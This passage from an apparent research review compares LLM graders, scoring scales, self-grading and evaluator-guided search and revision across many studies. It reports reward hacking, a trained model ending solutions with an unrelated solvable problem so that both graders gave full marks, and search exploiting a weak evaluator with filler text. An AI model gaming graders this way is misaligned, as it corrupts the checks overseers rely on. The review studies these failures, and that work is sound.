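A model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model checked them to produce training data. The researchers compared several ways of choosing which checks to train on.

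| Training data | F1, verdicts only | F1, rationale before each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, which the same model then criticized and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| One of 16 checks, matching the majority on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same, then criticized and revised | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| One of 16 checks, matching the majority on every step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
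| One check by a model that had the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The grader without rationales had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Faulty training rationales may be part of the reason. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, single checks matched their labels 76% of the time, and the step-by-step majority matched 89% of the time. With the better data, the gap between the two graders narrowed from 4.1 points to 1.8. With the best training data, the grader that wrote rationales scored higher on one of the four problem sets, MATH, by 70.3 to 67.9.

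This experiment isolates the effect of the rationale, but it doesn't compare written verdicts with numerical scores, because both graders wrote their verdicts as text and neither was a classifier. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which graders that wrote rationales outperformed classifiers.

The order reversed when the graders supplied the rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 41.1% accuracy on three sets of competition problems when trained with the grader that wrote rationales, and 34.0% with the one that wrote only verdicts. Rewards based on the known correct answers gave 38%. On six benchmarks, with one answer per problem, the gap between the two graders was smaller (47.4% and 44.1%).

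Rahman and colleagues attribute this advantage to the richer feedback in the rationales. But in this comparison the reward was only the final verdict, scored 0 or 1, so the model in training never saw the rationales. The rationales could have helped only by changing the verdicts. ProcessBench might not show whether the verdicts got better, because finding the first error is a different task from judging whether a whole solution succeeds.

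Rationales also didn't stop the model from exploiting the grader. Without strict rules on solution format, the model learned to end its solutions with an unrelated problem that it could already solve. Both graders gave these solutions full marks, while the model's accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

### Comparing the two kinds of grader

The table shows average ProcessBench scores that Rahman and colleagues and Nikulkov report for graders of different kinds.

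| Grader | Output | Training for grading | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Score | Labelled steps | 78.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues' 14B grader | Verdicts | Labelled steps | 67.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues' 14B grader | Rationales and verdicts | Labelled steps | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | Written judgement | None | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Written judgement | None | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Score | Steps labelled by people | 56.5 |
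| Nikulkov's 8B grader | Score | Correctness of final answers | 44.9 |

A classifier scored highest, but it has about five times as many parameters as Rahman and colleagues' graders. Output type doesn't explain the ranking well, since classifiers are at both the top and the bottom. Training seems to matter more. The 72-billion-parameter classifier scored 17 points higher than a general model of the same size that wasn't trained for grading, although the classifier also started from a model specialized in mathematics. Nikulkov's grader, which learned only from final answers, scored lowest.

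Most of these graders are built on models from 2024, and Rahman and colleagues did not test reasoning models as critics, so the table doesn't show how well current models would do. A fair comparison would use a classifier and a critique-writing grader trained from the same current model on the same labels.

### Does a wider scale help?

A grader that writes its score as text needs a scale, and a wider scale might allow finer distinctions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and included pairs of sentences to compare, summaries, moral choices and chatbot replies.

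They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. It is 1 when all raters give each item the same rating. It falls when raters order the items differently or when one rater is consistently more generous than another.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the model average |
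|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Overall, agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale and nearly as high on the 0–100 scale, so it didn't fall steadily as the range widened. The weak agreement on the 0–10 scale may come partly from the human raters, who were also least consistent with one another on that scale. By task, the 0–5 scale was best on four benchmarks, 0–10 on chatbot replies and 0–100 on sentence similarity.

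Raters could use fractions on every scale, and 3.7 out of 5 is as precise as 74 out of 100, so the study varied the range of the numbers but not how finely raters could distinguish items. It therefore doesn't show that coarse labels are better than fine scores, only that a wider range doesn't by itself bring a model's ratings closer to people's. The items weren't reasoning traces, so we don't know whether this holds for reasoning steps. Calibration could also change how the scales rank, because it would remove any consistent generosity or strictness that lowers the raw agreement.

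The choice of scale also matters for a system with a fixed threshold. Li and colleagues converted each model's ratings to a common range and checked whether they matched across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot replies. A threshold of 3 out of 5 may therefore not be equivalent to 60 out of 100, even for the same model and items.

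### What one average mark hides

A grader can also mark several properties of a whole solution. *Filtered Reasoning Score* uses a rubric with four marks from 1 to 5, based on Lee and Hockenmaier's categories:

- Faithfulness: the reasoning is consistent and has no hidden shortcuts.
- Coherence: the steps follow logically from one another.
- Utility: each step contributes to the solution, with correct calculations.
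- Factuality: the reasoning stays with the facts of the problem and invents nothing.

Faithfulness here is a judgement about the text. Unlike the experiments that alter a step, it doesn't test whether the model relied on its written steps.

GPT-4o-mini assigned the marks after receiving the problem, the full response and the correct answer. To check its marks, ten people marked 500 samples without seeing the marks it had given. The model's mark was within one point of the human mark 78% of the time, compared with 52% for two raters choosing marks at random. The rank correlation between the model's marks and the human marks was 0.73.

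The overall score is the average of the four marks, each rescaled to a range from 0 to 1. A solution with marks of 5, 5, 5 and 1 and a solution with four marks of 4 both score 0.75. The first may be a flawless argument about invented facts, while the second has small weaknesses throughout, so they need different fixes.

Logical quality also makes up about three quarters of the average, which is more than it appears to. Marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, so the grader was nearly giving the same mark three times. Factuality correlated at only 0.35 to 0.61 with the others. Reporting one mark for logic and one for factuality would lose little information and would show which of the two is weak.

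Averaging over many solutions also hides differences in how models' rubric scores change with confidence. *Filtered Reasoning Score* ranks each model's solutions by a confidence measure based on token probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average rubric score rose from 85.7 out of 100 in the most confident half of its solutions to 88.5 in the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7. Phi's most confident tenth was right slightly more often (79.3% against 77.1%), but many of those solutions continued with repetitive text after the answer. The repetition raised the token probabilities and lowered the rubric scores. A system that picks the most confident solution could therefore get a correct answer with a poor explanation.

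Rubric scores and the step scores from process reward models also don't measure the same thing. Their correlation was only 0.15 across all solutions, though it rose to 0.78 among the most confident ones, so a high rubric score doesn't reliably indicate a high step score.

### Judged and actual importance

A system with limited time for checking would also benefit from knowing which steps affect the outcome most. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by having a model continue its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. For each set of 50, they calculated the share that reached the original solution's answer, whether or not it was right. A step's importance is the share after it minus the share before it.

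In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps began with almost the same words, "Alternatively, maybe". In the first, the model suggested a mistake in the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching the original answer. In the second, it questioned the coordinates of one point, which led it to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

This measure differs from validity. In the library example, the step 4 × 18 = 72 is valid and necessary, but if the model always gets it right, the step doesn't change the chance of any answer, so its importance is zero. The wrong total of 67 could be very important, because it makes the wrong answer of 22 more likely.

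Fifty continuations give a rough estimate. When the chances are near 50%, the difference between two shares estimated this way has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the smallest change the researchers wanted to detect. So they looked for places where the share moved to a new level and stayed there over several steps. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have shifted the level by more than 10 points. In the main test, with solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps qualified.

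Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters then rated the importance of every step from −1 to 1. The researchers also trained a version of each model on measured values from other solutions to output a number directly. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-rated steps are mostly consequential and few consequential steps are missed. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Even perfect ratings would score less than 1 because the labels contain noise. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score by using half of the continuations to predict labels computed from the other half.

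The best model without this training scored a ninth of that maximum on familiar problem sets and a sixth of it on a new one. The training helped mainly on solutions with wrong answers.

| Trained graders, familiar problem sets | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Share of the top-rated 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |

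In solutions with wrong answers, the second figure was close to its estimated maximum of 61% to 62%. Du and colleagues warn that part of this success may come from an easy clue, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer. In solutions with right answers, the maximum was 72%, so the trained graders missed most of what they could have found.

The trained graders only output numbers, but they did much better than the untrained models, which could reason at length before rating. Learning from measured outcomes helped more than written reasoning did. But larger trained graders were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that the text lacks some of the necessary information. A step's importance depends on what a particular model would have done without it, and a grader that sees only one solution has to guess that. A written critique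 based on the same text would have the same limitation.

### When a model grades its own work

Li and colleagues cite evidence that models show self-preference, meaning they give unusually high scores to text they generated. The ownership test described earlier changed who appeared to have written an answer. Researchers can also test for self-preference by keeping a model's solutions fixed and changing the grader.

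In *Sci-ρ*, Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026) checked their benchmark of science and mathematics problems with figures by changing the grader. GPT-5.4 had graded its own solutions by comparing them with reference solutions, and the researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same solutions with the same prompts. Unlike the F1 in ProcessBench, the F1 here combines the share of the model's steps that are valid with the share of the reference steps that the model covers. Each problem had ten variants with different numbers or figures, and the worst-case score uses the lowest F1 among them.

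| Subject | Average F1, graded by GPT-5.4 | Average F1, graded by Gemini | Worst-case F1, graded by GPT-5.4 | Worst-case F1, graded by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.0 | 86.5 | 67.8 | 66.5 |
| Physics | 92.2 | 92.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Chemistry | 93.4 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| Biology | 81.1 | 80.0 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Computer science | 89.4 | 84.8 | 75.1 | 66.0 |

Gemini's scores were lower in nine of the ten comparisons, but most differences were small. The largest were in computer science, at 4.6 points for average scores and 9.1 for worst-case scores. The worst-case differences may be exaggerated because the lowest of ten scores is sensitive to a grader's random errors. A less consistent grader would produce lower worst-case scores even if it were equally generous on average.

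This check can't separate self-preference from strictness, because Gemini might also grade other models' solutions more harshly. Telling them apart would require both models to grade both sets of solutions. If GPT-5.4 were more generous than Gemini only towards its own solutions, that would be evidence of self-preference. The reference solutions may also have limited any bias, since the grader only had to compare steps with a known answer. A model that grades its own plan during a task usually has no reference solution.

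Training can make a model less lenient towards its own work. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique and a score of 0 or 1 after each of its steps. After learning to imitate critiques by GPT-5, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct final answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it both for solving problems and for judging its final answers correctly. After this, it rejected 42.6% of its wrong answers, but its acceptance of correct ones fell to 89.8%.

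The model's verdicts on individual steps had an F1 of 67.4, higher than that of any of seven separate process reward models, even though each of those used its best threshold for each problem set. Some of this lead may come from the labels, which GPT-5-mini produced. The model had learned from critiques by the closely related GPT-5, so its verdicts may have matched the labels partly because GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini tend to judge steps similarly.

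The trained model could also solve problems without writing critiques. Its average accuracy was 48.5% without them and 48.4% with them, so writing critiques while solving problems did not improve its accuracy.

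## Search and revision experiments that change the evaluator

A search program uses an evaluator's judgements to choose which partial solutions to continue, and a revision program uses them to decide whether to rewrite an answer or stop. The evaluator's benchmark score doesn't show how much these judgements help, but several experiments measure this directly by changing the evaluator, keeping the same model to propose solutions, and counting how many problems the system solves.

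### Labels, probabilities and written feedback in early systems

Tree of Thoughts (2023) has a model propose several next steps and judge the partial solution that each would produce. One of its test problems was the Game of 24, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. After each operation, the model labelled the remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and a program converted the labels to values and continued from the best few partial solutions. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) gives the values as 2, 1 and 0. For creative writing, the model instead voted for the best of several candidates.

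*Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Tree of Thoughts solved 56% of 100 relatively hard puzzles when it kept five states at each level and 37% when it kept one. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting solved 3%. These figures measure the whole search, so they don't show how much the labels contributed.

The labels also did not stand for particular chances of success. The prompt in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) uses the numbers 5, 7 and 8 as its example of "likely", because they are "within a reasonable range". But no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24, so the example teaches the model to write "likely" for a state that is certain to fail.

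Other search systems rank candidates by P(True), using the probability of "Yes".

In Reflexion and Self-Refine, also from 2023, the model produces a complete solution, criticizes it in prose and tries again with the criticism in its prompt. The Reflexion paper argues that such feedback gives the model a concrete direction for improvement. However, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that Reflexion used the known correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Its gains therefore don't show that a model can tell when its own answer is right.

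### One search decision

Suppose a program is searching for a way to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, and can keep two of four possible first moves. The labels and scores in this table are invented.

| First move | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 | Maybe | 0.62 |
| 9 + 13 = 22 | 4, 10, 22 | No | Maybe | 0.48 |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | No | Maybe | 0.35 |
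| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | Impossible | 0.04 |

The labels leave three states tied for two places. If the program picks among them at random, it drops the only good state one time in three. With the scores, it always keeps that state. But if the evaluator had given the good state 0.30 instead of 0.62, the program would always drop it, and choosing at random among the tied states would have been better.

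A program can break ties by asking for the label several times and adding up the values, but the result depends on the values chosen. Suppose one state gets "sure" and then "impossible", while another gets the middle label twice. With values of 2, 1 and 0, both total 2. *interwhen* (2026) uses 9 for "sure", 7 for "likely" and 1 for "impossible" on the same game. With those values, the totals would be 10 and 14.

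A program can avoid most ties, without further calls to the model, by using the probability of every grade instead of only the grade the model would write. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) does this in a search for explanations of how drugs act on diseases, where the model grades each state on a short scale. For example, a model might give "sure" 30%, "maybe" 60% and "impossible" 10% for one state, and 10%, 60% and 30% for another. It would write "maybe" for both, but if the grades count as 2, 1 and 0, the average values are 1.2 and 0.8.

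The model can also compare candidates directly. Sharon notes that this only orders the candidates compared, so a program can't use the result to rank states from different branches or add it to a path cost. Comparisons can also tie. A prompt in *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) tells the model to choose at random if both candidates can reach 24.

Calibration starts to matter when the program combines a score with another quantity. Some searches add a penalty for the steps taken so far to −log(score) and continue from the state with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step. A state three steps deep with a score of 0.80 has a total of 0.52, and a state one step deep with a score of 0.70 has a total of 0.46, so the program continues from the shallower one. If states scored 0.70 succeed only half the time, the shallower state's corrected total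 is 0.79 and the program should continue from the deeper one, even though the correction doesn't change which state has the higher score.

Pruning by threshold also depends on calibration. Tree of Thoughts solved crosswords by following one path at a time and abandoning states whose value did not meet a threshold. Sharon warns that this rule may remove nothing if the values are poorly calibrated, as would happen with a model that writes "95%" for almost every state.

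*Tree of Uncertain Thoughts* adds an estimate of the evaluator's uncertainty, based on 20 samples, to each value. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 56% to 65% when the search kept five states, and from 37% to 42% when it kept one. The test used only 100 puzzles, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

### How accurate an evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how the benefit of search depends on the evaluator. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries in SQL for 400 questions from a dataset called Spider and 300 from a harder one called Bird. It also wrote short Python programs to solve 500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The researchers compared three ways of using the evaluator's scores:

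- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction has the model revise the best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if a score exceeds 0.99 or if the score hasn't improved for three rounds.
- Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. To judge a step, it has the model complete the program in several ways and gives the step the highest score among them.

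They first simulated an evaluator whose accuracy they could set. It compared a program's output with the correct output to get a true score *s* between 0 and 1, then returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise.

Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. On the SQL questions, every method needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat taking the model's most probable answer. Tree search did worse than the other methods up to 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake them. Chen and colleagues conclude that both tree search and iterative correction need at least 90% accuracy to clearly beat re-ranking. That figure is low for iterative correction, which was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect.

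Even a perfect evaluator brought limited gains, as the percentages of problems solved show.

| Method, with a perfect evaluator | Spider | Bird | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 71.0 | 27.0 | 64.1 |
| Iterative correction | 76.0 | 32.7 | 66.0 |
| Tree search | 76.2 | 29.3 | 73.0 |

Only three of these six gains over re-ranking were statistically significant: the two on Spider and the one from iterative correction on Bird. The researchers ran tree search on only 100 of the arithmetic problems because it was so slow.

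They then tested real language models, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Each pair contained one correct and one wrong program, and accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct program scored higher. Some evaluators also saw what happened when the program ran, and a rule assigned a score of 0 to any program that failed to run.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
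| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0 | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7 | 62.1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B, with execution | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, with execution | 88.5 | 85.1 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with execution | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |

Much of the improvement came from the exact check. For CodeLlama-13B on Bird, giving a 0 to programs that didn't run raised accuracy from 49.4% to 78.8%. Also showing the model the programs' output added less than one point.

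Without execution, search often lowered accuracy. On Spider, the model's most probable answer was right 62.3% of the time, and all nine combinations of evaluator and method scored lower. With execution, most combinations beat that baseline, but neither tree search nor iterative correction was significantly better than re-ranking. GPT-3.5-Turbo was 90.0% accurate as an evaluator on a fixed set of Spider programs. With it, re-ranking solved 67.0% of the questions, iterative correction 67.5% and tree search 66.0%. The evaluator's accuracy was not enough to give either of the other methods a clear advantage over re-ranking, perhaps because a search keeps producing new programs that the evaluator may misjudge.

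GPT-4-Turbo's 93.8% on arithmetic was the only result above 90%, but the researchers left this model out of the full search tests because of its cost. So it remains unknown whether the most accurate evaluator would have made search worthwhile.

Two failures show how search can exploit a weak evaluator. On arithmetic, iterative correction with CodeLlama-13B solved only 10.2% of the problems, while choosing the most probable answer solved 39.4%. The model often added English explanations instead of fixing the program. The explanations shared words with the problem, which raised the evaluator's probability of "Yes" even though the output could no longer run. On Spider, the researchers examined 37 questions that, with their best evaluator, re-ranking got right and iterative correction got wrong. In 15 of them, iterative correction had already found a correct query and then replaced it with a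 wrong one that scored higher.

Tree search was also slow. Chen and colleagues describe it as at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. With real evaluators that did not use execution, tree search took 296 to 405 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 17 to 24 seconds for re-ranking and 41 to 76 seconds for iterative correction. It was therefore about 4 to 10 times slower than iterative correction.

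### Ties, ranking and calibration

With a perfect evaluator on Bird, iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search did not. In 12 of these, tree search failed to pick the right partial query from several with the same score. Ties were especially likely early in the search, when no completion was correct yet and every step scored 0.

These ties occurred with numerical scores, so numbers alone don't prevent ties. The score didn't reflect progress until a completion produced some of the right output. A label such as "maybe" could have separated the steps if the model could judge, even roughly, which was closer to a solution.

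The simulated accuracy τ also differs slightly from the pairwise accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured for real models. Suppose the true score is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and the evaluator inverts each score independently with probability 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, the correct program scores higher in 0.9² = 81% of pairs, the two tie in 18%, and the wrong one scores higher in 1%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, but a measure that gives no credit for ties would be 81%. The 90% figure is therefore only a rough guide to how much discrimination search needs from a model.

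Calibration is not required. The simulated evaluator was badly calibrated by design. If one program in five is correct, a program that the 90% evaluator scores 1 has a 69% chance of being correct, because 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69. Tree search could still use these scores because it always continues from the highest one, and re-ranking also uses only their order. In this experiment, calibration could have affected only the rule that stops iterative correction when a score exceeds 0.99.

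The results therefore leave open whether calibration would help a system that makes other decisions, such as whether to search at all. A system with a calibrated score for its first answer could accept that answer when it is probably right and keep the slow search for doubtful cases. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) applies a similar idea to single steps. It branches only where needed, which it decides by asking a model or by measuring agreement among several proposed actions. If four of five are equivalent, the agreement score is 0.8. The program needs a threshold for that score, so calibration could help there.

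### Revision with bare verdicts and detailed feedback

Revision experiments can measure the value of a verdict separately from that of an explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 solve Blocksworld problems, which require rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. After each failed attempt, GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times, with feedback either from itself or from VAL, a program that checks plans exactly.

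A single attempt per problem solved 40 of 100 problems. Feedback from GPT-4 raised this to 55, and feedback from VAL raised it to 88. The team then varied how much of VAL's information GPT-4 received.

| Feedback from the exact checker | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 40 of 100 |
| Right or wrong | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Right or wrong, plus the first error | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Right or wrong, plus all errors | 43 of 50 (86%) |

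Valmeekam and colleagues found that feedback naming the first error raised success by 12 percentage points over a bare verdict, and that listing every error added nothing further. They concluded that detail made little difference. With 50 problems per condition, the 12-point difference could be chance, but the test was also too small to rule out a useful effect.

As a verifier, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the system returned. This false-approval rate of 84% exaggerates GPT-4's weakness as a judge. The system stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so nearly every returned plan had its approval. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured the rate on a separate set of proposed plans and found 18.6%. Even that is high for a system that keeps generating plans until one is approved. If a model writes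 five invalid plans in a row and each has an independent 18.6% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 64%.

Stechly and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. The tasks were Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with disguised names for objects and actions, the Game of 24, and graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. They also tried repeating the original prompt without feedback until an exact checker accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

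| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 critiques itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, all errors | not applicable | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 attempts without feedback | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
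| Up to 25 attempts without feedback | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

In three of the four tasks, detailed feedback scored within a few points of a bare verdict. Repeating the prompt worked about as well and used fewer tokens, since the prompt didn't grow with each failed attempt. Most of the gain in these tasks came from trying many times with a checker that could identify a correct answer.

Blocksworld is a clear exception, where naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%. With 100 problems, that difference is too large to attribute to chance, but Stechly and colleagues describe the overall differences between feedback levels as very small. Perhaps naming the first error helps more in a plan because the moves before it can be executed, so the model can resume from there. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix an error can create a new conflict elsewhere.

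Self-critique reduced success in every task except Blocksworld. In graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected more than 95% of correct solutions, so the system discarded them and kept revising. GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. In graph colouring it cited connections that didn't exist, and in the Game of 24 it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 but still called it wrong.

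### Repair when the location is known

Tyen and colleagues studied finding an error separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of problem and recorded the first wrong step in each. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding that step and was right 52.9% of the time.

They then gave a program the true location of the error. The program kept the steps before the error and had PaLM 2 generate a different version of the wrong step and continue from there. As a control, they did the same from a random location. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

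| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Completing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Restarting from the known location fixed 7 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers than restarting from a random one. The gains are similar in size to those from Theron's inserted warnings, which also left most errors unrepaired. The figures for right answers that became wrong are less precise because most tasks started with only 45 right answers.

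PaLM 2 received no critique in this experiment, not even a message that something was wrong. The useful information was the number of the step to restart from, which a program can get from a step score as well as from a written critique. This also helps reconcile the result with the weak effect of detailed feedback in most of Stechly and colleagues' tasks. In those tasks, the model had to read the feedback and decide how to use it, whereas in this experiment the program made the model restart at the right step.

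Tyen and colleagues also simulated less accurate error finders. For most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers corrected exceeded the percentage of right answers made wrong once the finder was right 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than this, as was a small classifier they trained on four tasks and tested on the fifth.

Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how accurate the original answers are. For tracking swapped objects, the method corrects 43.9% of wrong answers but makes 6.7% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy would end at 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The two effects cancel at a starting accuracy of about 87%, so a procedure that helps a weaker model could hurt a stronger one, even with perfect knowledge of where the errors are.

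Tyen and colleagues also changed how the evaluator checked for errors. GPT-4 located 52.9% of errors when it answered only "yes" or "no" for each step, but 43.4% when it reasoned in writing first. The effect varied by task. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 65.3% to 90.7% on tracking objects but lowered it from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. The researchers suggest that longer outputs give the model more chances to report an error that isn't there.

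### Which findings still hold

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current systems. The broader finding that search needs a good evaluator has more support. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, reports that search often improves results by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, where exact checks are available. It usually adds little in open-ended tasks without such checks. The survey recommends simpler methods such as re-ranking when the evaluator is weak, the problem is easy, or evaluation takes up most of the computing budget.

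However, the survey relies partly on Chen and colleagues for its claim about weak evaluators, so it is not fully independent evidence. It also doesn't establish 90% as a general threshold. The required accuracy should depend on how often the model proposes a correct step, how many candidates it produces and how the search uses the scores.

*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* attributes the advantage of larger models in Tree of Thoughts mainly to generating better steps, not to judging them better.

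Later work also questions how well models use information about errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate errors in mathematical solutions even when they could see a reference solution. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answers and gave other models feedback over several rounds. Those models improved but levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached. Most of their remaining errors came from failing to use the feedback, not from faults in it. Tyen and colleagues' conclusion that finding errors is the main bottleneck needs qualifying, because a model can receive good feedback and still not correct its answer.

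Written explanations seem to have some value for revision. *CriticGen* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to score an answer, give a reason, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. The full version revised at least 62.3% of answers successfully, compared with 60.5% when trained without the reasons and 61.6% when trained without the suggestions. These differences are small, and they measure the effect of training on reasons and suggestions, not whether a reader of the critiques would revise better.

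None of these experiments changes only the format of the evaluator's output. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) comes close by comparing evaluators that use head-to-head comparisons, token probabilities and written scores. But their prompts also differ, and the task is to make tests of AI models look like real use, not to judge reasoning.

*TreeThink* (2026), a software library for mathematical search, makes a cleaner experiment possible by letting researchers switch between evaluators based on token probabilities, trained graders and tournaments of pairwise comparisons. An experiment could hold the model, prompt and candidates fixed and have the model judge each candidate once. The search would use the label the model wrote, the average value implied by the label probabilities, or a calibrated version of that average. If the search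 only ranks candidates, the two averages should lead to the same choices, and any advantage over the written label would come from finer distinctions. Adding a score threshold for backtracking would show whether calibration also helps.

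## Agents that rate their own progress in interactive tasks

In the Game of 24, a program can check whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, but there is no such check for an agent looking for an apple in a simulated kitchen. The agent could reasonably search the fridge or the countertop first, and which choice was better becomes clear only later. Hathidara argues that the correctness of a single action is therefore poorly defined in long tasks, and that an agent's score should instead predict whether the whole attempt will succeed.

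Much of the research uses simulated environments that respond in text:

- ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.
- TextWorld generates text adventure games.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.
- ScienceWorld sets elementary science experiments, such as boiling a metal.

A score can rank steps well by reflecting how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how close the attempt is to its end. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks six times each. It succeeds at the first task five times and gives each of those six attempts an 83% chance of success. It succeeds at the second task once and gives each attempt a 17% chance. These ratings are calibrated, and their AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. Within each task, all the ratings are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The ratings would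 help a system decide which task to take on but not when to abandon a failing attempt.

### Estimates during programming tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 programming tasks that require changes to several files of an existing project. One instance of a model wrote the solution, and another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success. The second instance could read the project's files but not run tests.

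| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, after the work | AUROC, after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

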